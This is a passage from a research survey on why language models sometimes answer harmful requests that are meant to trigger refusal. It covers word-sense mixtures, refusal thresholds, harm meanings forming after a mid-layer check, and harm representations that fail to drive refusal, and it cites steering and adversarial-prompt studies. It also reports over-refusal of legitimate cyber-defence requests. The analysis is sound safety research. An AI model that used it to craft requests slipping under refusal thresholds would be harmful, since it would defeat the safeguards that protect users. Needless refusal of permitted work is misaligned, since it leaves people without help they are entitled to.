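The idea that one vector can hold several meanings is older than chat models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. The classical account of such a vector as an average of sense vectors comes from their work:

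$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie}_1} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie}_2} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie}_3} + \cdots$$

Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that use that sense, because in their model of text, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of the words around it. If 70% of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing, then 70% of the contexts in that average are clothing contexts, so the clothing sense has a weight of 0.7.

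To test this, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words. They picked two unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either with a single invented word, and trained a vector for it. With ten pairs, the trained vector had a cosine of about 0.9 with the predicted sum. The cosine was still above 0.7 when they had merged about 90% of the vocabulary. They also tested real ambiguous words, using dictionary definitions and example sentences to estimate each sense's vector. The cosine between a word's vector and the space spanned by its senses was 0.72 to 0.76. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the space spanned by three senses.

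Sparse coding, a forerunner of the sparse autoencoder, then recovered the words' senses from their vectors alone. It described each word's vector as a combination of at most five directions from a shared set of about 2,000. For "tie", four of the five directions were for clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches and electrical wiring. The fifth, for opera singers, was a mistake, as the last direction or two often were. Both meanings of "superposition" apply here, because 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions have to overlap, and each word's vector is a mixture of several directions.

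Allowing more than five directions per word didn't help. A vector's length limits the total strength of its parts, so adding more parts makes some of them weak, and Arora and colleagues could not distinguish the weak ones from noise. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can miss a faint harmful meaning.

These results do not show that a single use of a word is ever mixed. The vector for "tie" is an average over millions of occurrences, almost all of which use just one sense. The hypothesis about refusal needs a mixture within one occurrence. Arora and colleagues do have a formula for that case, which they used to sort texts by word sense. For a word $w$ in context $c$, it weights the vector $v_a$ of each sense by how probable that sense is:

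$$u_c = \sum_a p(a \mid c, w)\, v_a, \qquad p(a \mid c, w) \propto \frac{p(a \mid w)\,p(a \mid c)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose a word has its harmful sense in 10% of its uses. The context must favour that sense over the harmless one by a factor of 13.5 to give it a weight of 0.6, and by a factor of 36 to give it a weight of 0.8. A context that fairly clearly favours the harmful sense can therefore leave the harmless one with substantial weight in the vector.

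*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* notes that a transformer need not follow this formula. *Backpack Language Models* (2023) does build a network around a similar sum, giving each word several sense vectors and using the context to weight them. In an ordinary transformer, the best reason to expect leftover meaning is that the starting vector's contribution stays in the residual stream until some layer writes its opposite.

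Traces of the original word persist. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a third that shared most of the original's words but meant something different. At every depth, the activations for the original were sometimes closer to those for the third sentence than to those for the paraphrase. These errors became less common in later layers, but instruction tuning did not eliminate them.

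This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because a trace of the word's form is not the same as a trace of its harmless meaning. The pattern across layers also fits the hypothesis poorly. Linear probes had the most trouble identifying the original word around the middle of the network, and recovered some accuracy later. Researchers often measure refusal in the middle layers too. Joad and colleagues, for example, took their refusal direction for Gemma-2-9B-IT from layer 20 of 42. If the leftover harmless meaning fades along with the word's form, it may be near its weakest in the layers where it would have to interfere with refusal. The comparison is rough, since Rizwan and colleagues studied other models, and Joad and colleagues read the direction at a chat-template token rather than at the word itself.

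### A model with two thresholds

A small model shows how a mixture could produce an answer without a refusal. Let $u_s$ be the direction of the harmless meaning and $u_h$ the direction of the harmful one, both of length one and at right angles. The activation is

$$h = a\,u_s + b\,u_h$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two meanings. If the model answers, the answer follows whichever meaning is stronger, so a harmful answer requires only $b > a$. This is a relative test. The model refuses if the harm reading $u_h^{\top}h$ reaches a fixed level $\theta$, which is an absolute test. Set the refusal threshold $\theta$ to 0.8 and let the two strengths add up to one, as the weights in the formula for word senses do.

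| Harmless strength | Harmful strength | Harm reading | Result | Harm reading if the directions overlap by −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Answers the harmless meaning | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Answers the harmful meaning | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | Refuses | 0.88 |

Refusal fails whenever the harmful strength is between 0.5 and 0.8. The directions are perpendicular, so superposition in the strict sense does not contribute to this failure.

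The relative test is a natural assumption because a language model gives each possible next token a score, and the tokens' probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The small differences that remain between a word's senses in the late layers can also be enough to change the model's predictions. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* reports that copying the late-layer vector of an ambiguous word from one sentence into another moved the model's predictions toward those for the first sentence. The experiment favours this result somewhat, because the researchers kept only pairs of sentences with clearly different predictions. One of the paper's example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", also cannot work as intended, because the sentences are identical up to "bank" and the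 vector for that word is therefore the same in both.

The absolute test needs more justification, because starting a refusal is also a choice between tokens. Suppose the score for opening with a refusal rises with the harm reading, while the score for opening with an ordinary answer depends on neither meaning. The two scores are then equal at one particular harm reading, which is the threshold. The probability of refusal is

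$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(u_h^{\top}h-\theta)}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how steep the change is. With $\kappa = 20$, the model refuses 2% of the time at a reading of 0.6 and 88% of the time at 0.9. If the score for an ordinary answer also rose with the harmless meaning, refusal would become a relative test too.

Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so every reading depends partly on the length of the whole vector. If the vector contained only the two meanings, rescaling it to length one would raise the reading in the middle row from 0.60 to 0.83, and the model would refuse. But real activations contain much more. If the rest of the vector is ten times as long as either meaning at full strength, rescaling divides all three rows by nearly the same number, and a fixed threshold still works.

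Overlap between the two directions would add interference to the harm reading. With an overlap of −0.2, the reading in the middle row falls from 0.6 to $0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. The harmless meaning's reading also falls, from 0.4 to 0.28, so the harmful meaning's lead grows from 0.20 to 0.24. Negative overlap makes refusal less likely and the harmful answer more secure, but the effect is modest. The range of harmful strengths at which refusal fails grows from 0.5–0.8 to 0.5–0.83. Positive overlap narrows the range, and an overlap of 0.6 would eliminate it.

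This view requires the refusal threshold $\theta$ to be above 0.5. With a lower threshold, the model would refuse every mixture in which the harmful meaning dominates, and some in which the harmless one does. Safety training may not determine the threshold. If nearly all the training examples are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, any threshold between the two groups separates them equally well, so the model could end up with a high or a low one.

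### How fixed the refusal level is

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) measured such a threshold directly in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests in an ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could act through software tools. For each setting, they plotted the probability of refusal against the harm reading just before the first word of the reply, and defined the threshold as the reading at which that probability is 50%.

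With tools, the curve was close to a step, as the two-threshold model assumes, and the threshold lay within the range of the harmful requests' readings. In conversation, the curve was much flatter. In five of the eight models, the threshold lay below the readings of all the harmful requests, so those models were more likely than not to refuse even the requests with the lowest readings. A mixed request could still fall below the threshold, but such low thresholds leave less room for that than the threshold of 0.8 in the example.

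The threshold was higher with tools than without them in all eight models, so a harm reading that leads to refusal without tools may not lead to refusal with them. Some of the difference could come from the measurement. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted a separate harm direction in each setting, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.22 to 0.71, so equal readings may not mean equal amounts of harm.

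Needless refusals raise a different problem for the model. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. Language models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Stating a defensive purpose or explicit authorisation did not remove the effect. If the strengths of the harmful and harmless meanings had to add up to one, the harmful meaning of a mainly harmless request could never exceed 0.5, and a language model with a refusal threshold of 0.8 would never refuse it.

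The simplest fix is to let the strengths of the two meanings vary independently. A request with a harmless strength of 1 and a harmful strength of 0.85 would then trigger a refusal, even though any answer would have followed the harmless meaning. But this weakens the original explanation, because if a vector can carry both meanings at nearly full strength, the harmless meaning does not dilute the harmful one. Something else must then explain why the harmful meaning is weak. Another possibility is that certain words raise the harm reading directly, whatever they mean in context.

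### Why refusals might rise for another reason

The original argument for the hypothesis was that refusals became more frequent as the harmful sense strengthened. This pattern would occur if the strength of the harmful meaning gradually approached a threshold for refusal. It would also occur if the surrounding text gave the model more evidence of the user's intent. For example, a fire investigator and an arsonist mean the same thing by "accelerant", but further context can reveal which of them is asking.

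Surrounding text can also make a model more willing to refuse in general. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated this willingness from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

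$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion $c$ measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means more refusals of both kinds. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. If $c$ drops to −0.5 while $d'$ stays the same, it refuses 93% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones. Someone who counted only the harmful requests would wrongly think the model had become better at recognising harm.

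Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the user's request the same and varied the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Across 13 models, the type of instruction accounted for 29% of the variation in $c$ that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for $d'$. All 13 were more willing to refuse when the instructions emphasised refusing than when they emphasised answering. Clearer instructions also made the models refuse more without reliably improving their ability to separate harmful from harmless requests. The results for the three proprietary models rest on only 28 to 30 requests each.

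In the two-threshold model, a model that refuses more readily has a lower threshold $\theta$. Adding an amount $\alpha$ of the harm direction to every activation is equivalent to lowering this threshold by $\alpha$. Consistent with this, Joad and colleagues found that refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together as they increased the strength of steering. A rise in refusals of harmful requests could therefore come from either a higher harm reading or a lower threshold. Testing harmless requests in the same surroundings would help to separate the two, because a lower threshold should increase refusals of those as well.

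*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to construct such comparisons. It includes a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of each of 115 tasks, matched for subject, type of task and level of detail. Without this matching, malicious prompts may also be more technical or more specific than benign ones, and any of these differences could explain a change in the model's behaviour. The matched versions separate intent from topic, but the original argument requires a comparison in which intent stays constant and the strength of a harmful meaning varies. The most direct way to make that comparison is to leave the text unchanged and strengthen the harmful meaning inside the model.

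Uppaal and colleagues also found that small changes in wording often switched responses to the ambiguous prompts between safe and unsafe. A harm reading close to a threshold would produce this pattern. But they paraphrased only the ambiguous prompts, so their results cannot show whether clearly malicious prompts, which should have readings well above the threshold, get more stable responses.

### What the hypothesis predicts

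The hypothesis is hard to refute if $\theta$ can take whatever value fits each result. Researchers therefore have to measure the threshold first, on separate requests in the same setting, and only then look at the requests that the model failed to refuse. With the threshold known, the hypothesis makes several predictions:

- When a model answers the harmful meaning, its harm reading should be higher than for harmless requests and lower than the threshold. This has to hold for individual requests. An average reading of 0.6 could also come from a group in which 60% of the requests read 1 and the rest read 0, with no mixtures at all. Readings as high as those of refused requests would count strongly against the hypothesis.
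- As the harmful meaning strengthens, the model should move from harmless answers to harmful ones and then to refusals. If it goes straight from harmless answers to refusals, there is no range in which the meaning is strong enough to answer from but too weak to refuse. Scoring has to distinguish a harmful answer from a clarifying question or a safe alternative, since none of these is a refusal.
- Adding the harm direction should restore refusal, and the amount required should match how far the reading falls short. In the example, a reading of 0.6 needs another 0.2, and a reading of 0.75 needs only 0.05. Matched harmless requests should still get answers at these doses. If the required amount is unrelated to the shortfall, the harm reading is probably not what decides refusal.
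- The weak harm reading should appear in the vectors from which the model decides whether to refuse, such as those at the end of the prompt. If the ambiguous word's own vector carries the harmful meaning at full strength and the later vectors carry almost none of it, the problem lies in passing the information on.

Removing the harmless meaning would restore refusal only if it had been strongly suppressing the harmful one, through a more negative overlap than −0.2 or through competition between the two in later layers. With perpendicular directions, the harm reading is 0.6 with or without the harmless meaning, which is below the 0.8 needed for refusal. With an overlap of −0.2, removing the harmless meaning's contribution raises the reading only from 0.52 to 0.6. If refusal did not return, that would rule out strong suppression, but the harmful meaning could still be too weak on its own to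 trigger refusal.

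## The view that the safety check runs before the harmful meaning has formed

Yona and colleagues raised the possibility that refusal is determined before the harmful meaning has fully formed. Suppose the harm reading is 0.6 at the layer where this happens, and a reading of 0.8 would have triggered a refusal. The reading may still be growing and reach 0.9 a few layers later, too late to prevent an answer. They also raised the possibility that the harmful meaning stays too weak, in which case the reading would never rise above 0.6.

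A similar fault in software is called "time-of-check to time-of-use". *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes a version that affects AI agents, in which the agent validates a file or a reply from another program, something modifies it, and the agent then uses the modified version because the old one passed. In a language model, the thing checked would be the vector for a word or request. Middle layers would check it for harm, later layers would change it, and the answer would draw on the changed version. The analogy is loose because the change in software comes from outside, while the model's own layers change the vector as they compute what the text means.

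### Why an earlier layer cannot see a later result

The state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$ depends only on states from the layer below, at that token and at earlier ones:

$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + F_\ell\left(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t}\right)$$

Here $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ adds. If a harmful meaning first appears in a word's vector after layer 20, then layer 21 is the first that can read it, at that word or a later one. Layer 14 can't read it at any token. More prompt text doesn't change this, because every later token goes through the layers in the same order, and its layer 14 reads only what layer 13 produced. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that a longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper. Later text can help only by making the meaning plain enough for the lower layers to compute.

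Information from later layers can get back to the early layers only through text. Each token the model writes enters the next pass at the first layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) therefore treats written tokens as bottlenecks, and measures how much step-by-step computation a model can do between one and the next. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a single token carries at most 17 bits, while a residual stream vector contains thousands of numbers. If the answer opens with "Sure", almost none of the harmful meaning gets back to the early layers, but if it names something dangerous, most of the meaning does.

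The timeline below shows an imaginary 32-layer model that checks for harm at layer 14 and refuses if the reading is at least 0.8. It covers two requests, one whose harmful meaning forms slowly and one whose harmful meaning stays weak.

| Point in the computation | What happens | Harm reading, slow meaning | Harm reading, weak meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | The model is still working out words and grammar | 0.1 | 0.1 |
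| Layer 14 | The check runs, and neither request triggers a refusal | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Layer 20 | The context has settled the meaning | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Layers 21–32 | Later layers choose the first word of the answer | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Layer 14, later in the answer | The check can now read the harmful words already written | High | High |

The two requests look the same at the check and differ only afterwards. In a real model, comparing values across layers is harder because activations usually grow with depth, so 0.8 at layer 14 may not mean the same thing as 0.8 at layer 20.

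Let $\ell_c$ be the last layer at which the check takes in new information, $\ell_m$ the layer after which the harmful meaning is strong enough to trigger it, and $\ell_u$ the last layer at which that meaning can still affect the content of the answer. The failure occurs when

$$\ell_c \le \ell_m < \ell_u$$

So the meaning has to be late for the check and still early enough for the answer.

### Meanings that arrive too late

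Research outside safety provides decent evidence that a model can work something out too late to use it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. It examined questions that models got wrong even though they knew both facts separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the linking entity, such as John Lennon, first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Only four of the six models showed this delay, and the other two showed the opposite.

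Biran and colleagues then copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same token, which gives the model more layers to work out the answer. For up to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, at least one choice of the two layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such choices, so a few successes could be luck. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) gives another possible explanation, that the copied vector simply makes the model more likely to recall the relevant facts, whether or not it had been recalling them too late.

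*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports a cleaner test. The questions again needed two steps, such as finding a person's country and then its head of state. Shi replaced the vector at the end of the phrase describing the country with the model's own vector for that country, at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, this worked at layers 2 to 10. Across the models tested, accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% they reached when the question named the country directly. The replacement failed at late layers, even though it supplied the right entity there too and only the timing differed.

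The same result poses a problem for the view about refusal. Recalling facts for a harmful answer is much like the second step in these questions, so a meaning that forms too late for the check may also form too late for the answer. For the view to hold, the last layer at which a meaning can trigger refusal would have to come before the last layer at which it can guide factual recall. The problem is partly reduced because the first few words of an answer are often generic. Once the model has written one specific word, it can use that word from the first layer when processing later tokens, so the late meaning has to influence only a few tokens directly.

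It is also unclear whether harmful meanings form that late. According to *AnchorRep* (2026), roughly the first 30% of a transformer's layers usually handle words and grammar, those from 40% to 60% of the way through carry both meaning and safety features, and those after 65% prepare the output. If meaning and safety features develop in the same layers, the gap between them is narrow. In LLaMA-2-13B, word vectors had lost most of their link to the word without its context by layer 10 of 40. The view is therefore more plausible for meanings that take unusually long to work out, for example because the context has to override what a word nearly always means.

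### Where the model decides

The case for an early check rests largely on experiments that locate refusal in the middle layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied MLP blocks from safety-trained models into their base versions, each time keeping the block that raised refusal most. It traced refusal mainly to blocks in the middle of the network. Steering also tends to work best there.

But the layer where steering works best may not be the layer where the model makes its decision. A direction added at layer 10 stays in the residual stream, so it can still affect a decision made at layer 18, possibly after the layers in between have strengthened it. The same direction added at layer 17 would not be strengthened in this way. A steering sweep therefore shows where adding the direction has the most effect, but the decision could happen many layers later. Experiments that transplant blocks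 raise a similar doubt, because all the layers above the transplanted blocks still run.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests more directly when the decision to refuse becomes fixed, by patching activations between matched requests that differ in harmful content. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content lowered the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16, halfway through the model. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama commits to refusing before that layer. However, adding harmful content at layer 16 still raised the refusal signal. This counts against the check-before-use view, which requires the check to miss harmful content that appears late. Only the same test at higher layers could show when Llama stops responding to added harmful content.

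Other models can still change their decision later. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B responded coherently at their middle layers even when harmful content was taken out. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning could change its decision. When Reblitz-Richardson started the reasoning with an analysis that pointed to harm, the model refused all seven benign requests tested. Because the reasoning is text, whatever it states re-enters at the first layer, and the check can run again.

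In some models, refusal itself forms in late layers. Khindkar and Povarova found that the features involved in refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has 42 layers, concern the content of the request at layer 9 and the wording of a refusal, such as apologies and warnings, at layer 31. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tracked the word "sorry" through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B in 17 refusals. It was never the leading candidate before layer 22 and always was by layer 23. The paper warns that this does not locate the decision, and a model could well decide in its middle layers and choose its words later. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) looked for the decision by patching single attention heads between prompts that a model needlessly refused and prompts it answered. This changed the outcome only occasionally, mostly when the heads were in late layers, which suggests that the decision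 is spread over many components and has no single moment of checking.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) describes the clearest case of late refusal, in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. Steering had the most effect in layers 5 to 10, but their estimates of what drives the refusal words pointed to the last layer. Adding the harm direction in a single pass made refusal words more likely for a couple of layers, but the effect was gone by the output. When they added it at every step of the answer, refusal returned in many cases. Sarvam-30B therefore seems to assemble a refusal over the course of the answer, though Kompella and Mahajan could not test this part of their account on their second model. If it does, a harmful meaning that forms late would have many chances to influence the refusal.

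The decision to refuse is spread over token positions as well as layers. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that two 3-billion-parameter models build refusal most actively at the token right after the harmful phrase, before the end of the prompt. A researcher who reads only the last token could misjudge when the decision forms. However, if the harmful meaning needs 20 layers to form, a check at layer 14 misses it at every token position.

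### Harm that a model registers and still answers

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied versions of Llama-3-8B that save computation by skipping layers for some tokens. One version, which can skip any of layers 17 to 32, gave harmful answers to 41.7% of the requests in one test set, compared with 8.3% for the full model. Running all the layers while the model read the prompt lowered the rate to 9.6%, but running them all only while it wrote the answer lowered it to 36.4%. So the upper half of the network contributes a good deal to safety while the model is still reading the request.

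The first of these repairs also raised needless refusals on another test set from 12.0% to 27.6%, so part of the gain came from the model refusing more readily. When all layers ran in both phases, harmful answers fell to 7.6% and needless refusals to 7.2%, so the model did get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Li and Harris next trained a probe for harmful intent at every layer, using the last token of the prompt. By layer 16 it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 95% of the time. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 led to a harmful answer even though the probe classed them as harmful at layer 20 (a positive danger margin).

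These 62 prompts show that a readable harm signal does not guarantee refusal, but they do not show whether the signal came too late. Timing could explain the failure if the margin first turned positive at layer 19, after a check at layer 14. If the margin was already positive at layer 12, the signal was available to the check but did not trigger a refusal. The probe's accuracy at layer 16 makes this second explanation more likely for many of the 62, but that figure covers all the test prompts together. Settling the question would require the layer at which the margin first turned positive for each of the 62 prompts.

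In another experiment, Li and Harris restored one skipped layer at a time while the model read the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 cut harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring layer 32 changed nothing. Refusal in this model therefore still depends on layers well above the middle. This result and the earlier finding that harm was readable at layer 16, before these layers run, both count against a check that finishes by layer 14. Effects on individual prompts were much rarer when two automatic judges had to agree. By that standard, changing whether a single layer ran altered the outcome in seven of 177 prompt-layer pairs.

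In their last test, Li and Harris used a prompt that asked for a tutorial on finding and repairing weaknesses in login systems. They replaced only the vector at its last token, at layer 16, with one from a matched harmful request on the same subject. The model now opened with "I am not capable of providing tutorials" and then outlined how developers can repair such weaknesses. Inserting the prompt's own vector changed nothing, and a random vector of the same length did not produce the refusal-like opening.

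The test appears to show that a harmful state arriving at layer 16 can still reach whatever produces refusals. However, it used only one pair of prompts, and the model went on to help. The donor's vector may also have carried a refusal signal that the lower layers had already computed, in which case the transfer is weak evidence about when the model checks for harm. Finally, all of these experiments used layer-skipping models, whose failures may have causes that an ordinary transformer does not share.

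*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models in which the limit on layers is weaker. These models send the vectors through the same layers several times, so the early layers can read what the late layers produced on the previous loop. If refusal failed because the harmful meaning formed late, probes should find little harm information after one loop and more after several. In these models, the probes found harm information already present at shallow depth, before the refusal direction had settled. Adding the refusal direction to one model after a single loop raised refusals of harmful prompts from 32% to 91%, and of harmless prompts from 49% to 69%.

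### Recognition during the answer

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures harm and refusal separately, before and during the answer. Before the answer, it takes the harm direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at a template token just after it. During the answer, it averages activations over the first 32 tokens. The harm direction is then the difference between harmful and benign answers, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful answers.

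They then used three kinds of adversarial prompt that had got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Before the answer began, each kind had its own pattern at layer 27 of 32:

- The harm reading was high and the refusal reading low.
- The refusal reading was raised, but the harm reading was negative, below that of benign requests.
- Both readings were low, close to those of benign requests.

During the answer, both readings were strong for the first two kinds and moderate for the third. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change its response. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the third pattern was similar, but the first two were less distinct, with fairly high readings on both directions.

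"Too late" here means late in the text, whereas the check-before-use view is about late layers. The return of the signals fits that view, because the model's own words re-enter at the first layer, where the lower layers can detect harmful ones. But the signals would also return under any explanation in which the prompt itself looked harmless. The size of the return may also be overstated, because Chua and colleagues took each group's reading at the token where it peaked.

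The readings before the answer are more informative. If the harmful meaning formed after the check, the harm reading should be low in the middle layers and rise in the later ones. None of the three patterns in Llama shows this. In the first, the harm reading was already active at layer 12 and stayed active to layer 28. In the second it was negative at nearly all layers, and in the third it stayed near zero throughout. These are averages at one token, so they could miss a late rise in some prompts or at the harmful word itself. They suggest that Llama registered the harm but didn't act on it in the first case, and didn't register it in the other two.

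Chua and colleagues also trained models to keep the two signals together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines between the activation and the two directions, each at its own token. The training loss on harmful and harmless requests includes

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\,p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

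The first term pushes both cosines up to at least 0.5, and the second pushes both down to zero or below. Both terms also apply to the answer's first 32 tokens. Chua and colleagues used them only in a few late layers, where harm and refusal are most distinct, and recomputed the directions every 200 steps as the model changed. They also trained the model on written refusals and penalised changes to its behaviour on harmless requests.

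The method sharply reduced compliance with adversarial prompts. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), the average score over four kinds of prompt fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen-2.5-7B, while general abilities stayed about the same. In Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 0.618 to 0.064. In Qwen-2.5-72B it fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but needless refusals on one test set rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

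Leaving out parts of the training shows what contributed. The scores below cover three of the four kinds of prompt.

| Training | Harmful-answer score, Llama | Harmful-answer score, Qwen | Needless refusals, Llama | Needless refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Without the coupling terms | 0.233 | 0.400 | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| Coupling on the prompt only | 0.120 | 0.147 | 3.9% | 5.7% |
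| Coupling on the answer only | 0.113 | 0.217 | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Coupling on both | 0.120 | 0.173 | 3.5% | 2.6% |

If the main problem were that the model recognises harm only after it starts answering, training on the answer should be essential. But training on the prompt alone did about as well in Llama and better in Qwen. Even for prompts where both readings had been low before training, answer-only training helped more than prompt-only training in Llama (0.22 against 0.27) but less in Qwen (0.33 against 0.27). Coupling at both positions mainly reduced needless refusals.

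The method's success also does not show that a broken link between harm and refusal caused the original failures. Despite the name "coupling", the loss adds two separate terms, one to raise the harm reading and one to raise the refusal reading. A model trained this way could refuse more because its harm signal is stronger, its refusal signal is stronger, or both. The prompts with low readings on both stayed close to benign ones after training and remained the hardest to handle. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any harm signal for the training to strengthen.

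### When timing and strength both matter

A meaning that is half-formed when the check runs is a mixed representation. In the timeline, the slow request has a harm reading of 0.6 at layer 14, and the rest of the meaning there may well be harmless. A check at layer 20 would have caught this request, and so would a check at layer 14 with a threshold of 0.5. The same failure can therefore be described as a signal that was too weak or a check that ran too early. The two cases differ only in the later layers, before the model writes its first word, where a slow meaning reaches a level that would have triggered refusal and a weak one does not.

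## The view that the model recognises harm but refusal does not act on it

A harmful meaning could also be strong and form early enough, yet still not lead to a refusal. On this view, one part of the model represents a request as harmful and another part produces refusals, but on some prompts the first does not trigger the second. One of the three kinds of adversarial prompt that Chua and colleagues examined fits this view. Before the answer began, the harm reading was high and the refusal reading was low.

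A short formula keeps the possibilities apart. Let $s$ be the harm reading and $r$ the refusal signal, which has to reach the threshold $\theta$ before the model refuses:

$$r = \gamma s + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ is how strongly harm drives refusal, and $\beta$ is the contribution of everything else in the prompt. Suppose the refusal threshold $\theta$ is 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the model refuses a request whose harm reading $s$ is 0.9. It answers the same request if $\gamma$ drops to 0.7, which makes $r$ 0.63, or if the rest of the prompt contributes −0.3, which makes $r$ 0.6. In all three cases $s$ is 0.9, whereas it would be low if the harmful meaning were too weak.

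The view holds only if $s$ and $r$ are separate quantities, $s$ stays high on requests that the model answers, and $s$ normally causes refusals.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Arditi and colleagues could not tell whether their direction represented harm or refusal, because their models refused almost every harmful prompt. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, avoided this problem by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

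Zhao and colleagues read the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. At each token, they used the requests that the model had handled correctly to form two reference clusters, one of refused harmful requests and one of answered harmless requests. They then checked which cluster was closer to the requests that the model had handled incorrectly.

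| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the instruction, the activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they tended to group by whether the model refused or answered. When the model answered a harmful request, information about the harm was therefore usually available a few tokens before the reply began.

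Zhao and colleagues found a harm direction by subtracting one cluster centre from the other at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering could not show that the two do different things. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a user's prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, which made a word of agreement the correct answer for a harmful prompt.

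| Prompt in the question | Answer without steering | Answer after steering along the harm direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The results for the harm direction are good evidence. Adding it produced agreement, so it cannot simply make the model more likely to refuse. The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the harmless prompts that this direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. But adding it also produced "No" for harmful prompts, where "No" is wrong. A direction that makes words like "No" more likely would give both results whether or not it changed the judgement.

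Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test on newer models. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter version of the Llama test, which used a random direction of the same size as a control, the harm direction flipped none and pushed the replies toward "safe". The causal evidence is therefore better for Qwen than for Llama 3.1.

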